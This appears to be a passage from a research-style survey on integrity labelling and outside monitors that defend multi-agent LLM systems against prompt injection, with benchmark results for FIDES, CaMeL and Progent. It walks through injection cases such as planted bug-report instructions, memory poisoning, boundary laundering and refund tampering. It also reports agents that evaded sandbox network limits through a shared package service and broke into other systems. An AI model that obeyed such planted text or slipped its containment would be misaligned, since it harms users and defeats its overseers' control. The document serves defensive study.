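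Any hierarchy in which a strong agent acts on what weak agents find needs at least one place where the integrity of a report is raised. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's screen, points out that data-dependent tasks are impossible without one.

### Certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson described an older form of endorsement in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Their model has constrained data items, whose validity the system must protect, and unconstrained data items, which include anything a user or an attacker types in. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either turn it into constrained data or reject it, and its certifier must have verified that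 it does this safely for every possible input.

The "every possible value" condition is easy to meet for a bug number, because a procedure can compare the number with the tracker's list of 40 open bugs and reject anything else. Nobody knows how to write such a procedure for patches, because nobody can list the safe ones in advance.

Clark and Wilson also separated duties, so that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, and only the certifier may change the list of people allowed to use it. For the software company, this means O may call an endorsing procedure but must not be able to edit its code or its list of accepted values.

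### Answers too narrow to hold an instruction

FIDES (Costa et al.) can endorse an answer because of its type. It adds a type to each label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action based on an untrusted yes/no answer but not on untrusted text.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent asks a quarantined model for a yes or no and reads only that answer before deciding. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has then technically read untrusted data, but they think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. Their benchmark tests didn't restrict output types, so the good results aren't evidence for this method. *Preventing Prompt Injection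 with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a quarantined agent can pass on only values of a fixed set of data types that excludes free text.

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, compared with about 5.3 for a choice among the 40 bugs, but n yes/no answers can carry n bits. If O asks separately whether each of the 40 reports is urgent, the answers could carry 40 bits, enough to encode any eight-letter package name (8 × log₂ 26, or about 38 bits). O is unlikely to decode the name from the answers unless something prompts it to, but the type-directed design still caps the length of lists to prevent such decoding.

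Retries also count towards the total. Garby and colleagues describe a similar leak in CaMeL, though of secrets instead of untrusted data. The code around CaMeL's interpreter could rerun a blocked program without limit, and each run revealed one more bit of the secret.

Limiting the number of bits O receives restricts how much an attacker can tell it, but not how much damage a false answer can do. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines separate measures for contamination, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and suppression, the amount of correct information that the outputs lose. If O asks whether any report describes data loss and gets a false "no", the contamination is at most one bit, but O has lost all the correct information it asked for.

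Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent onto the path an attacker wants. If the manager's rule is to withdraw the release when any report describes data loss, anyone who can file a report can probably get the release withdrawn. So when the company decides which answers to accept, it should give more weight to the harm a wrong answer could do than to the number of bits in the answer. A wrong bug number wastes a release, which the company can probably tolerate.

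Types that hold more information are riskier. Seip and colleagues built attacks in which the planted value has the same type as the correct one, such as a malicious web address in place of the correct address. A rule that W may return only a well-formed package name would accept the name of the attacker's package.

### Checks by ordinary code

A stronger check compares the value with something the attacker couldn't influence. In Seip and colleagues' system, a component that never sees the value works out from trusted sources what it should be. This expectation can be a single value, a set of values or a pattern. Ordinary code then tests whether the value matches. For example, suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. If the expectation includes "termcolor", the name becomes trusted. An attacker can make this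 check fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it.

With Qwen3.8-27B as the model, this system completed 86.2% of tasks on one benchmark, and no attack succeeded. An earlier design that falls back on asking the user completed 18.5%.

The method requires a rough idea of the answer in advance, from a trusted source. The company has no such source for the most urgent public bug. But it knows which packages its product may use, so it could keep a level 2 list of them and reject any patch that adds another. That would stop the attacker's package, though not malicious code written directly into the patch.

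An endorsement should also cover only one use. Santos-Grueiro warns that otherwise a value that should serve only as evidence can end up being used to choose or authorise an action. In his system, a model may propose a value, but only trusted code can release it, and only for one field of one action. For example, a file path taken from a test log may fill the path field of an edit, but it can't be used to choose which command to run.

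A patch needs more than field checks because its content changes what the product does. Santos-Grueiro requires authorisation for the exact change a patch would make to a known state of the repository. Across 400 programming tasks, his system allowed no unauthorised actions and completed 231 tasks safely. He notes that a properly authorised patch can still be wrong.

Tests are the most obvious automatic check on a patch. If they pass, the program gives the expected results in the cases they cover. A patch that fixes the crash and also adds the attacker's package would probably pass, so tests are good evidence that the bug is gone but poor evidence that nothing else has changed. A malicious patch can also alter the tests, or detect when it is being tested and run its harmful code only at other times. Using the release branch's own copy of the tests prevents the alteration but not the detection.

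### Human approval

A person can judge a patch in ways that no fixed check can, but the system has to define what the approval covers. In APPA, which Kravchenko and colleagues built, an approval covers one exact call, works once and leaves the agent's label unchanged. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* ties each approval to the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If an attacker swaps the payee after the user has approved a payment, the approval is void.

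*PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that ties an approval to a value and a tool, and keeps the approval as long as the agent keeps its copy of the data. The user doesn't have to answer the same question twice, but the approval can remain in force after the reason for it no longer holds. If the company's approvals lasted that long, O could republish a patch that a developer had approved and later withdrawn.

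People can also approve material before an agent reads it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on code repositories, supports this. It ranks content as merged, approved, unapproved or none, mostly by the author's relationship to the project. A gateway removes anything below a chosen minimum before the agent sees it, and for public repositories the default minimum is "approved". A maintainer can raise a stranger's bug report to "approved" with a label such as "human-reviewed" or, if the project has turned this on, a thumbs-up. By default, reactions count only if they come from accounts at the "approved" level or above, and a refusal overrides an approval.

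In Biba's terms, this is a ban on reading down combined with manual endorsement. The company's maintainers could approve the genuine bug reports, and O could then read them directly. But someone would have to read all 40, which is the job the manager wanted to delegate. The approval should cover only the text the maintainer saw, because the author of a public report can usually edit it later. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that anything an attacker posts from a compromised maintainer's account still counts as approved.

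Approval protects against an agent only if the agent can't act without it. GitHub (2026) describes another feature in which agents suggest changes to bug reports and a person accepts them. It calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to make the changes can make them without approval. By contrast, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the security principles of Agentic Workflows, so an agent's changes are checked before they take effect.

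The reviewer can be misled too, and frequent requests make careless approval more likely. *PerMIT* points out that what an agent displays can influence what the user types next, which the system then treats as trusted. If W writes in its summary that fixing bug 17 requires a certain package, the manager might type "add that package", and O would receive the attacker's request as a level 2 instruction. A reviewer should therefore look at the patch itself, along with a list of changed files and new packages generated by ordinary code, rather than rely on W's summary.

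### Agreement between sources

Two level 0 reports that agree are still at level 0, because a combination takes the lowest label among its sources. A policy that raises their level for agreeing is justified only if there is some reason to believe that one attacker couldn't have caused both reports.

If two subagents read the same page, their agreement doesn't justify raising the integrity of their reports. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being corrupt. Two independent sources are both corrupt only 1% of the time, but if both subagents read one page, the chance that both read corrupt text is still 10%. The second subagent helps only against random misreadings. Reading different bug reports isn't enough either, because an attacker can file several.

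*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls this manufactured corroboration. In its design, an untrusted value can drive an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that action. Its example of a valid pair is an internal registry and a bank's confirmation. Untrusted items never count as confirmation, however many there are, and no item can confirm itself. An exhaustive search of a small model of the system, with 3,270 reachable states, found no way to bypass the rule. The guarantee depends on the system labelling every item's origin correctly, and the operator still has to decide which sources are independent.

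The labels that list everyone who may have written to a piece of data would help with that decision. If two lists overlap, one person could have influenced both items. The lists for any two public bug reports overlap, since anyone could have written either report. The company might instead accept W's choice if bug 17 ranks first in both its support staff's records and its crash statistics. The crash statistics are the weaker source if outsiders can submit false crash reports.

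Asking more subagents can also add support for the wrong answer. Mao and colleagues studied tasks where at least one subagent gave an unsafe response. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents instead of choosing how many to ask, the share of tasks with evidence against that response rose from 16.2% to 35.2%, but the share with evidence for it also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%. The risky response remained the preferred one more often after a correction from the orchestrator's own model family (24.0% of tasks) than after one from another family (3.3%).

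### A second model as judge

If a developer asks another model whether W's report is safe, that model has the same problem as O under the ring policy. The report can influence its verdict, so the verdict is at level 0 too. Seip and colleagues give the example of a package name that begins "this-is-the-right-package" and continues with an instruction to send data somewhere.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines the property such a judge would need. Write f(x) for the judge's decision about untrusted data x, and δ for a change to x that is irrelevant to the task. Judgment integrity requires

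f(x + δ) = f(x) for every such δ.

A hidden request for a good mark shouldn't change an agent's review of a scientific paper, because the request is irrelevant to the paper's quality. Tests cover only some of the possible changes to irrelevant text, and an attacker can search for one that they missed. Even a judge that ignores all irrelevant text could believe a lie about the task. A false claim that bug 17 destroys customer data is relevant to the bug's urgency, so it could still change such a judge's verdict.

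APPA lets an operator give a model the power to approve calls, within limits set beforehand. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may err. Letting a model approve calls seems reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, such as putting a bug in the wrong category, but not for publishing.

It is safer to let the judge refuse but not approve. Seip and colleagues do this when deciding which parts of a screen to trust. One model proposes rules without seeing the text on the screen, and a later check that sees the text can only remove them. An attacker who fools this check gains nothing beyond what the proposed rules already allowed.

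An extra check doesn't always help, though. Mao and colleagues tested a compulsory check before any change, using Minimax-M3 in three agent programs. In two of the programs, six of eight measures of vulnerability improved. In the third, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator, six got worse.

### Signatures and reputation

A signature on W's report proves only where it came from, so the report stays at level 0. Verifying a subagent's identity can even increase harm. When Mao and colleagues gave the orchestrator proof that its subagents' displayed identities were genuine, the harm score rose in all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 in one but only from 16.7 to 16.9 in another. The orchestrator probably treated proof of a subagent's identity as a reason to believe its report. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements. These tests used only Minimax-M3, so the size of the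 effect may differ for other models.

Reputation has the same weakness. GitHub's filter automatically counts content from certain bots as approved, including Dependabot, which proposes package updates. Those proposals normally quote release notes that the package's author wrote, so an outsider's text can reach an agent under a trusted name. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* avoids this by treating a trusted tool's output as untrusted whenever any of its inputs is untrusted.

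Signatures are useful for approvals, where the system must verify who gave the approval. A developer's signature on a patch shows that the developer approved that exact patch.

### What may trigger an endorsement

Endorsement would be useless if low-integrity data could cause its own promotion. For example, an attacker could write in a bug report that the security team has reviewed it and that O should endorse it. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore looks for approvals only in trusted records and ignores the word "approved" in untrusted text.

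The general principle comes from work on releasing secrets, where robust declassification requires that an attacker can't influence what a program releases or whether it releases it. Programming languages enforce this by allowing a release only at points in the program that untrusted data can't affect. For O, the equivalent is that both the decision to request an endorsement and the rule for granting it must be at level 2. Seip and colleagues' robust endorsement adds that the value under review must not influence what the system compares it with.

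Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition called transparent endorsement, under which a system may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" as a formula. If the auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's own choice, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. As *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains, a transparently endorsed value contains nothing that its supplier didn't already know. A policy that satisfies both conditions is called nonmalleable, after a property of encryption schemes that stops an attacker from turning one encrypted message into a related one.

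Agents can use handles to perform Bob's trick. Suppose the company endorses any patch that comes with the manager's secret approval code. If W can attach a handle to the file that holds the code, W's submission will contain the right code even though neither W nor the attacker has seen it. The company could prevent this by accepting the code only from someone with permission to read it.

Garby and colleagues make endorsement, which raises the integrity of data, an explicit instruction in their programming language, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. They also prove that endorsement leaves the language's confidentiality guarantee intact. They criticise FIDES's exception for small types because, on a given run, nobody can tell an intended exception from a real leak.

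### APPA's disposable branches

APPA combines several of these methods. When it refuses a call, it also lists the registered ways to make the call possible, such as getting an approval, having trusted code clean the data, or moving a risky read into a separate branch. The branch works as follows:

1. The parent agent starts a child and fixes the shape of the answer in advance. The shape can include yes/no values, numbers within limits, choices from a fixed list and short lists of these, but no free text.
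2. The child receives a copy of the parent's conversation and starts with the parent's label. If it started with a higher one, the parent could use it to launder data it had already read. Approvals that the parent has not yet used don't carry over.
3. The child reads the untrusted material, and only its own label falls.
4. The child submits its answer. Ordinary code checks the shape, passes on the permitted fields and discards the child's conversation.

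The parent can also abandon the child, which leaves the parent's label and conversation unchanged. This does not undo anything the child has already done outside the conversation, such as sending a message.

In Kravchenko and colleagues' example, a support agent needs information from a public bug page. Its subagent returns a ticket number, a severity and a component, and the support agent can still write to internal databases afterwards. If the company allowed 40 ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, each answer would carry at most about 10.3 bits.

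The shape check alone doesn't make the answer trustworthy. Kravchenko and colleagues say that a hijacked child can still choose a false value from the permitted ones, and that the answer stays untrusted unless the operator has explicitly decided to raise its integrity. Archestra's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a product built on APPA, says that a reply in the agreed shape "keeps the agent's trust", but this is true only if the operator has accepted the risk of false answers.

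### From bug report to release

The software company can now complete the manager's request. It sets the rules in advance in a level 2 file that no agent can change.

| Step | Condition | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| W picks a bug in a disposable branch | the answer is one of the 40 open bug numbers | raised from 0 to 2 |
| F reads that bug's report and writes patch_1 | the patch changes only source files and adds no unlisted package | 0 |
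| T runs the release branch's tests on patch_1 | the tests pass | 0 |
| A developer reads patch_1 | the developer approves this exact patch for the current release branch | raised from 0 to 2 |
| T tests the approved patch again | the answer is "passed" | raised from 1 to 2 |
| O publishes | the action and the patch are both at level 2 | 2 |

The attacker's package fails at the second step because it isn't on the approved list. The checks in the second and third steps can safely rely on level 0 results because they can only stop the release. If either check fails, the program ends the attempt without telling O why. The company should limit the number of attempts, since each one gives O another bit of information that an attacker may have influenced.

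The procedure relies mainly on the developer's approval, which lapses if anyone changes the patch or the release branch. The tests run again after the approval because a malicious patch could have faked the first result. T works at level 1, so O can read the second result and stay at level 2 only if the company endorses that result. An attacker who had corrupted T's logs could at worst produce a false "passed", and O would then publish a faulty fix, though a developer would still have read it.

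For some bugs, the company could do without the developer. Suppose the product has 500 source files. W could name the file where the crash occurs and choose one of 20 kinds of error. Together with the bug number, these answers carry at most about 19 bits. If the company endorses them, O can read the company's own code and write the fix itself, and the patch starts at level 2 because O has read no stranger's text. An attacker could still send O to repair a working file, and O must be able to find the fault from so short a description.

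## What enforcement guarantees and what it leaves open

The release procedure protects the company only if a monitor outside O's model enforces it. The monitor then blocks every attempt by O to publish until the action and the patch are both at level 2.

Enforcement guarantees that no consequential action goes ahead unless its labels satisfy the policy, whatever the model has read or outputs. The guarantee holds whichever model O runs, so the company wouldn't have to establish it again after switching models, but it requires everything around the model to work correctly.

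### What the guarantee assumes

The monitor has to check every route to an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but ran one network diagnostic command without approval. An attacker could use that command to send out secrets. The software company would have a similar gap if the monitor guarded O's publishing tool but O could also upload files from a command shell.

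Enforcement also requires that an attacker cannot change the monitor, its policy or the records it trusts. In another case from the same paper, an outside document could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory feature, which was presumably meant to record the user's own preferences. The Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

A monitor that nobody can alter can still have badly written checks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors on 33 attack variants. A list of permitted tools let 27 of them through, simple checks on arguments let 18 through, and stricter checks let 6 through. The best monitor, which gave the agent only the permissions its task needed, let 1 through. All four ran as ordinary code outside the model, so moving enforcement out of the model isn't enough by itself to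 stop these attacks.

Finally, the labels have to be right when data enters the system. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) shows how this can fail with a tool that the operator has declared free of side effects. The tool receives a private email in one call and returns its text in the next. CaMeL labels the returned text as public and lets the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocks the agent from sending the same email directly.

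The integrity version of this mistake could happen if W and P shared a search tool that kept text between calls. When P searched the release policy, the tool might return text from a web page that W had opened. That text would be labeled level 2, so O could read it and still publish. A label that is too low does less damage, because the monitor then only refuses something it could have allowed.

### Securing each agent separately

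Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another, even if each agent has its own sound monitor. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an orchestrator with two subagents and ran CaMeL in all three. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere too. The orchestrator and the database agent treated this text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. It then planned an extra email and sent the data to the attacker.

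Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can pass one call's result into another call. If the agent that reads the data has a subagent, it can put the data into the subagent's instructions. If it has only a parent, it returns the data to the parent, which can include the data in its next instructions to that agent.

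Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into instructions and variables. The instructions can't depend on any tool result, and the variables carry data and a record of its origin. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

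All the attacks in that 0.2% used boundary laundering. The rate is low, but an attacker who targeted this gap could probably succeed much more often. In the software company's case, O therefore has to pass report_1 to F as labelled data. If O's program pasted the report into F's instructions, F's own monitor would treat the attacker's sentence as a request from O.

### Explicit and implicit flows

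In an explicit flow, data is copied into something else or used to compute it, as when a bug title ends up in a release note. In an implicit flow, data determines which action happens, even if none of the data appears in the action.

Suppose O has read W's report and can now either start T or open another bug page. The company's policy restricts only consequential actions, and neither counts as one. Biba's A3.3 would stop O from starting T, but a looser policy might not. If W's report mentions failing tests, O sends T the fixed message "run all tests". Otherwise it opens the page. T receives none of the text of W's report, but whoever wrote the bug report has influenced whether T runs.

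Costa and colleagues prove that their basic labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Let d be all the data that the tools can read or change, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run, so that the run turns d into g(d). Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if the two differ only in secret data. A run that starts from d₁ and has effect g satisfies explicit secrecy if

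g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁.

The same g appears on both sides. The definition replays the same tool calls on different secrets, even if those secrets would have led the model to make different calls. Non-interference, a stronger property, lets the second run take its own course. If that run has effect g′, non-interference requires

g(d₁) ≈ g′(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁.

For integrity, the definitions are the same except that d₁ ≈ d₂ means the two differ only in untrusted data. Suppose the company treats T's record of test runs as trusted. Replaying O's calls with a different report from W produces the same record, because T receives the same fixed message, so the integrity version of explicit secrecy holds. But non-interference fails, because in a real run with a different report, O might open the bug page instead, and the record would have one fewer entry.

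Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because enforcing non-interference would essentially ban any tool call that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data. The integrity version would ban changes to anything at level 2 once any tool had read something at level 0. After W had read the bug reports, O couldn't publish even a finished release, although O had seen only a handle. Tracking only explicit flows is an established compromise. Costa and colleagues note that it is also made in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones.

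In practice, FIDES blocks some implicit flows too, such as O's decision to publish after reading W's report, because that decision carries the context label. The remaining implicit flows go through calls the policy doesn't restrict and answers the company has endorsed. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a related effect, "branch steering", in which untrusted data determines which branch of a plan runs but can't add new branches.

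The proof has other limits. It treats the model as a deterministic function, whereas models in ordinary use often give different outputs for the same input. It also leaves out timing and other side channels. Narisetty and colleagues report that the designers of a similar system, CaMeL, demonstrated two side-channel leaks in it, one through an error that an attacker can trigger.

### Evidence from attacks

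In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test, no attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The test paired each ordinary task with every attack goal in the same setting and used one fixed attack, the most effective against GPT-4o on the benchmark's leaderboard. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted 3 successes against FIDES and 160 against the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues then excluded cases in which the monitor had actually blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had changed only text.

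The score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary agent with the same kind of policy checks also scored zero. The labels also came from the benchmark's own attacks, so a working monitor was almost certain to score zero. The test is good evidence that the monitor worked as designed, but it can't show how well an operator would label data without knowing the attacks in advance.

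Tests with fixed attacks have overstated the security of defences before. Narisetty and colleagues describe twelve defences that relied on models or filters to resist planted text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a gate that checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. Progent doesn't track integrity, so it doesn't implement Biba's policies, but it also enforces its rules outside the model.

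Progent is vulnerable because a model writes the rules and can loosen them as tool results come in. The adaptive attack tried to exploit this by presenting the harmful action as a routine, already permitted step. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
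| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the attacks failed there even without a defence. The means without those tasks would be about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written template on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight tasks in each setting, so the results may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

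*AutoDojo* (2026), which refines its attacks automatically over several rounds, succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier attack. Without a defence, it succeeded 52.4% of the time. So far, Progent seems to resist adaptive attackers much better than the twelve earlier defences did.

There is less evidence for systems that use labels, and it doesn't support a general claim of near-zero risk. *A2M* (2026) ran an optimised attack against FIDES-style labels on one model, GLM-4.6, and succeeded in 11.1% to 22.9% of attempts, depending on the attacker's goal. *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from applying CaMeL's main principle in a gate on command-line tools. Neither result settles how secure the original systems are. *INFUSE*, for example, tested a simplified adaptation because moving all of CaMeL into its benchmark was too large a job. But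 the results suggest that a design's guarantee may not hold in someone else's implementation.

### What a correct monitor still lets through

An attacker can corrupt a task without making the agent do anything unusual. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99 as the correct amount. The agent has to pay a refund anyway, so the attack only needs to change the amount.

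Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases and tested them on five models. They kept the harmful outcome the same within each case and varied the argument for it in the planted text. The table compares a plain request for the higher refund with false claims about the refund rules and about the amount already authorised. The filter is a model meant to remove suspicious text before the agent reads it.

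| Planted text | No defence | Filter | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request ("issue a refund of…") | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| A false rule ("policy requires…") | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 1.4% |
| A false fact ("the authorised total is…") | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 1.3% |

The filter caught most requests but missed many false facts, which look like ordinary data. Progent made little difference because refunds are a permitted action and Progent's rules seldom fixed the amount. CaMeL did far better because its policies required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Zhang and colleagues wrote those policies and labelled each field themselves. Agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the agent never reached the refund step.

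These results favour checking the integrity of every argument that matters, but such checks can't catch a false value from the proper source. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, the buyer would have been the proper source, and a false answer would have been ordinary misinformation. The same is true of a stranger's account of a crash in one of the 40 bug reports.

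Some false content gets through because the policy has to allow the actions that carry it. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. Their strictest monitor still let through an unauthorised effect in 23.1% of episodes, either false text in a report the agent was allowed to write or a harmful link in an email it was allowed to send. The environment had only 13 kinds of task, so the figure probably means three of them were open to this.

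Aljumaily and colleagues rated none of these effects as severe, but they scored severity by tool, so any false file counted as 3 out of 10 whatever it contained. That score is too low for a company whose product is made of files. They also tested two small real models, which attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. The monitor therefore stopped most of the attacks that had already succeeded against the models, which supports the central claim for outside enforcement, although the attacks were fixed in advance.

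Keeping O's context clean also doesn't protect a person who reads what W wrote. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. No tool call goes wrong, but the user never learns what the other emails said. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from its aims.

The user can bring hostile text in directly. If the manager pastes a customer's email into the request, the program gives the whole request level 2, including anything an attacker wrote in the email. O can then act on the attacker's text even if every later check works correctly. An interface could reduce this risk by asking users to attach outside text separately and giving the attachment level 0, but it would rely on users to do so.

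Finally, the operator may have written the wrong policy, or the model may misunderstand a trustworthy request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats writing the right policy as an open research problem, because users say what they want in ordinary language while a monitor needs exact rules. If the company's list of permitted packages includes a dangerous one by mistake, the monitor will allow it.

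### When the orchestrator itself is the threat

MITRE distinguishes external threats from internal ones. An external threat comes from another part of the system, such as a program that supplies false data. An internal threat comes from within a program that is malicious or, more likely, incorrect. MITRE compares internal threats to people harming themselves by neglecting their health, which keeping attackers away wouldn't prevent.

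Biba's policies address only external threats. A monitor can check which objects a program reads and changes, but it can't determine from those accesses whether the program is doing its job properly. MITRE left that to program verification, and nobody has yet verified a model like O's.

This exclusion matters most for the bugs that O can fix without a developer, where its patch starts at level 2. If O accidentally creates a security hole in such a patch, the monitor will let O publish the patch without any person having looked at it. The label is still correct, since no outsider corrupted the patch.

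The company could cap the integrity level of everything the model writes. If O's patches never started above level 1, each would need endorsement before release, even when O had read only trusted text. The developer would then have to endorse every patch, unless the company was willing to rely on tests instead.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a security policy should hold whether a forbidden action results from outside manipulation, model error or the model's own misaligned aims. A rule that lets O publish whenever its context is trusted fails this standard, because O can still make a mistake or misbehave in a trusted context. A rule that requires a developer to approve the exact patch meets the standard, as long as O can't get around the monitor.

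A capable model may find a way around enforcement without an attacker's help. The same paper describes an incident at OpenAI during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Without direction from any outside attacker, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package service to communicate with each other and get past network restrictions. While pursuing their assigned tasks, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

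The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf, and agents could write to it as well as read from it. The paper concludes that the incident was a failure to check every route and doesn't prove containment impossible. That seems right, but closing every route is difficult when agents depend on large general-purpose services. The software company should carefully check its own package downloads, because if W, T and O all used one package service that W could write to, W could leave text there that reached O without a label.

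## What the rules cost in completed tasks and human approvals

A monitor that refused every action would protect the software company perfectly and be useless. The case for Biba's rules therefore also depends on how much legitimate work they allow. Enforcement has four costs:

- The monitor may refuse a legitimate action, such as publishing a good fix.
- The model may botch a task because handles and plans made in advance are harder to use than plain text.
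- Extra model calls take time and money.
- A person may have to approve actions that the monitor would otherwise refuse.

A developer can often avoid a refusal by accepting a different drawback. The system can ask the manager to allow the action, which adds an approval, or hide W's report behind a handle, which makes the model's job harder. Most tests measure refusals and failures from the harder job together, as the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it.

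### How quickly an orchestrator loses its level

Refusals become more likely as O reads more, because of label creep. Suppose O reads n reports, and each independently has a 20% chance of containing untrusted data. O stays at level 2 only if all n reports are clean. The probability of that is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one report, about 33% for five and about 11% for ten. To keep a 90% chance of staying at level 2 after ten reports, the company would have to reduce each report's chance of containing untrusted data to about 1%.

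The 20% is an illustration, and real reports are rarely independent. If ten subagents rely on the same source, either all of their reports are clean or none are, so O keeps its level 80% of the time. A source that anyone can write to, such as the public bug tracker, always lowers O's level on the first read.

The order in which O reads and acts also affects how many actions the monitor allows. If O takes one consequential action after reading each of the ten reports, the monitor allows about 3.6 of the ten on average (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰). If O reads all the reports first and then takes all ten actions, the average falls to about 1.1.

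### What FIDES lost in 2025

Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks using GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. They ran a plain agent and FIDES, each with and without policy checks. With checks on, the plain agent's context label fell as soon as it read anything untrusted.

| Tasks | Plain agent | Plain agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
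|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced the number of tasks the plain agent completed by at least half in every setting except travel. It lost nothing in travel because many of those tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, as long as no private data leaks. FIDES did worse in travel because the plain agent could read the hotel reviews directly, while FIDES had to query a quarantined model in 90% of the tasks and pass on its answers by handle, which GPT-4o did unreliably.

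The two columns for FIDES separate botched tasks from refused ones. Averaged over the four settings, GPT-4o completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks with FIDES's handles than without them, before any checks. The checks lowered completion by another 10.6 points, so most of the loss came from the handle interface rather than from enforcing Biba's rule.

With o1, a stronger model from the same period, the pattern reversed. The checks lowered task completion by 16.8 points, and the handles lowered it by 6.4. FIDES with checks completed about 61% of tasks using o1, compared with 50% using GPT-4o.

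A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. Under these policies, an agent that made no mistakes could complete every data-independent task, or 95% of the tasks in office work, 90% in travel, 56% in banking and 57% in chat. With checks on, o1 completed 56.2% in banking and 54.3% in chat, roughly the limit in both. It completed 64.5% in office work and 68.0% in travel, where a better model could complete many more.

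Costa and colleagues examined GPT-4o's failures by hand and judged most of them intended. In banking, for example, reading a file of instructions lowered the context label, so the monitor refused the payment described in the file. Other failures were mistakes. In one chat task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent still asked for a list of channels, which lowered its label.

CaMeL's own figures look better. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. They also list a reported loss of only about 2% for RTBAS, a system in which a language model helps decide which labels apply. The loss is probably smaller partly because the model can remove restrictions that a fixed rule would keep, which also weakens the guarantee.

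### Stricter checks and newer models

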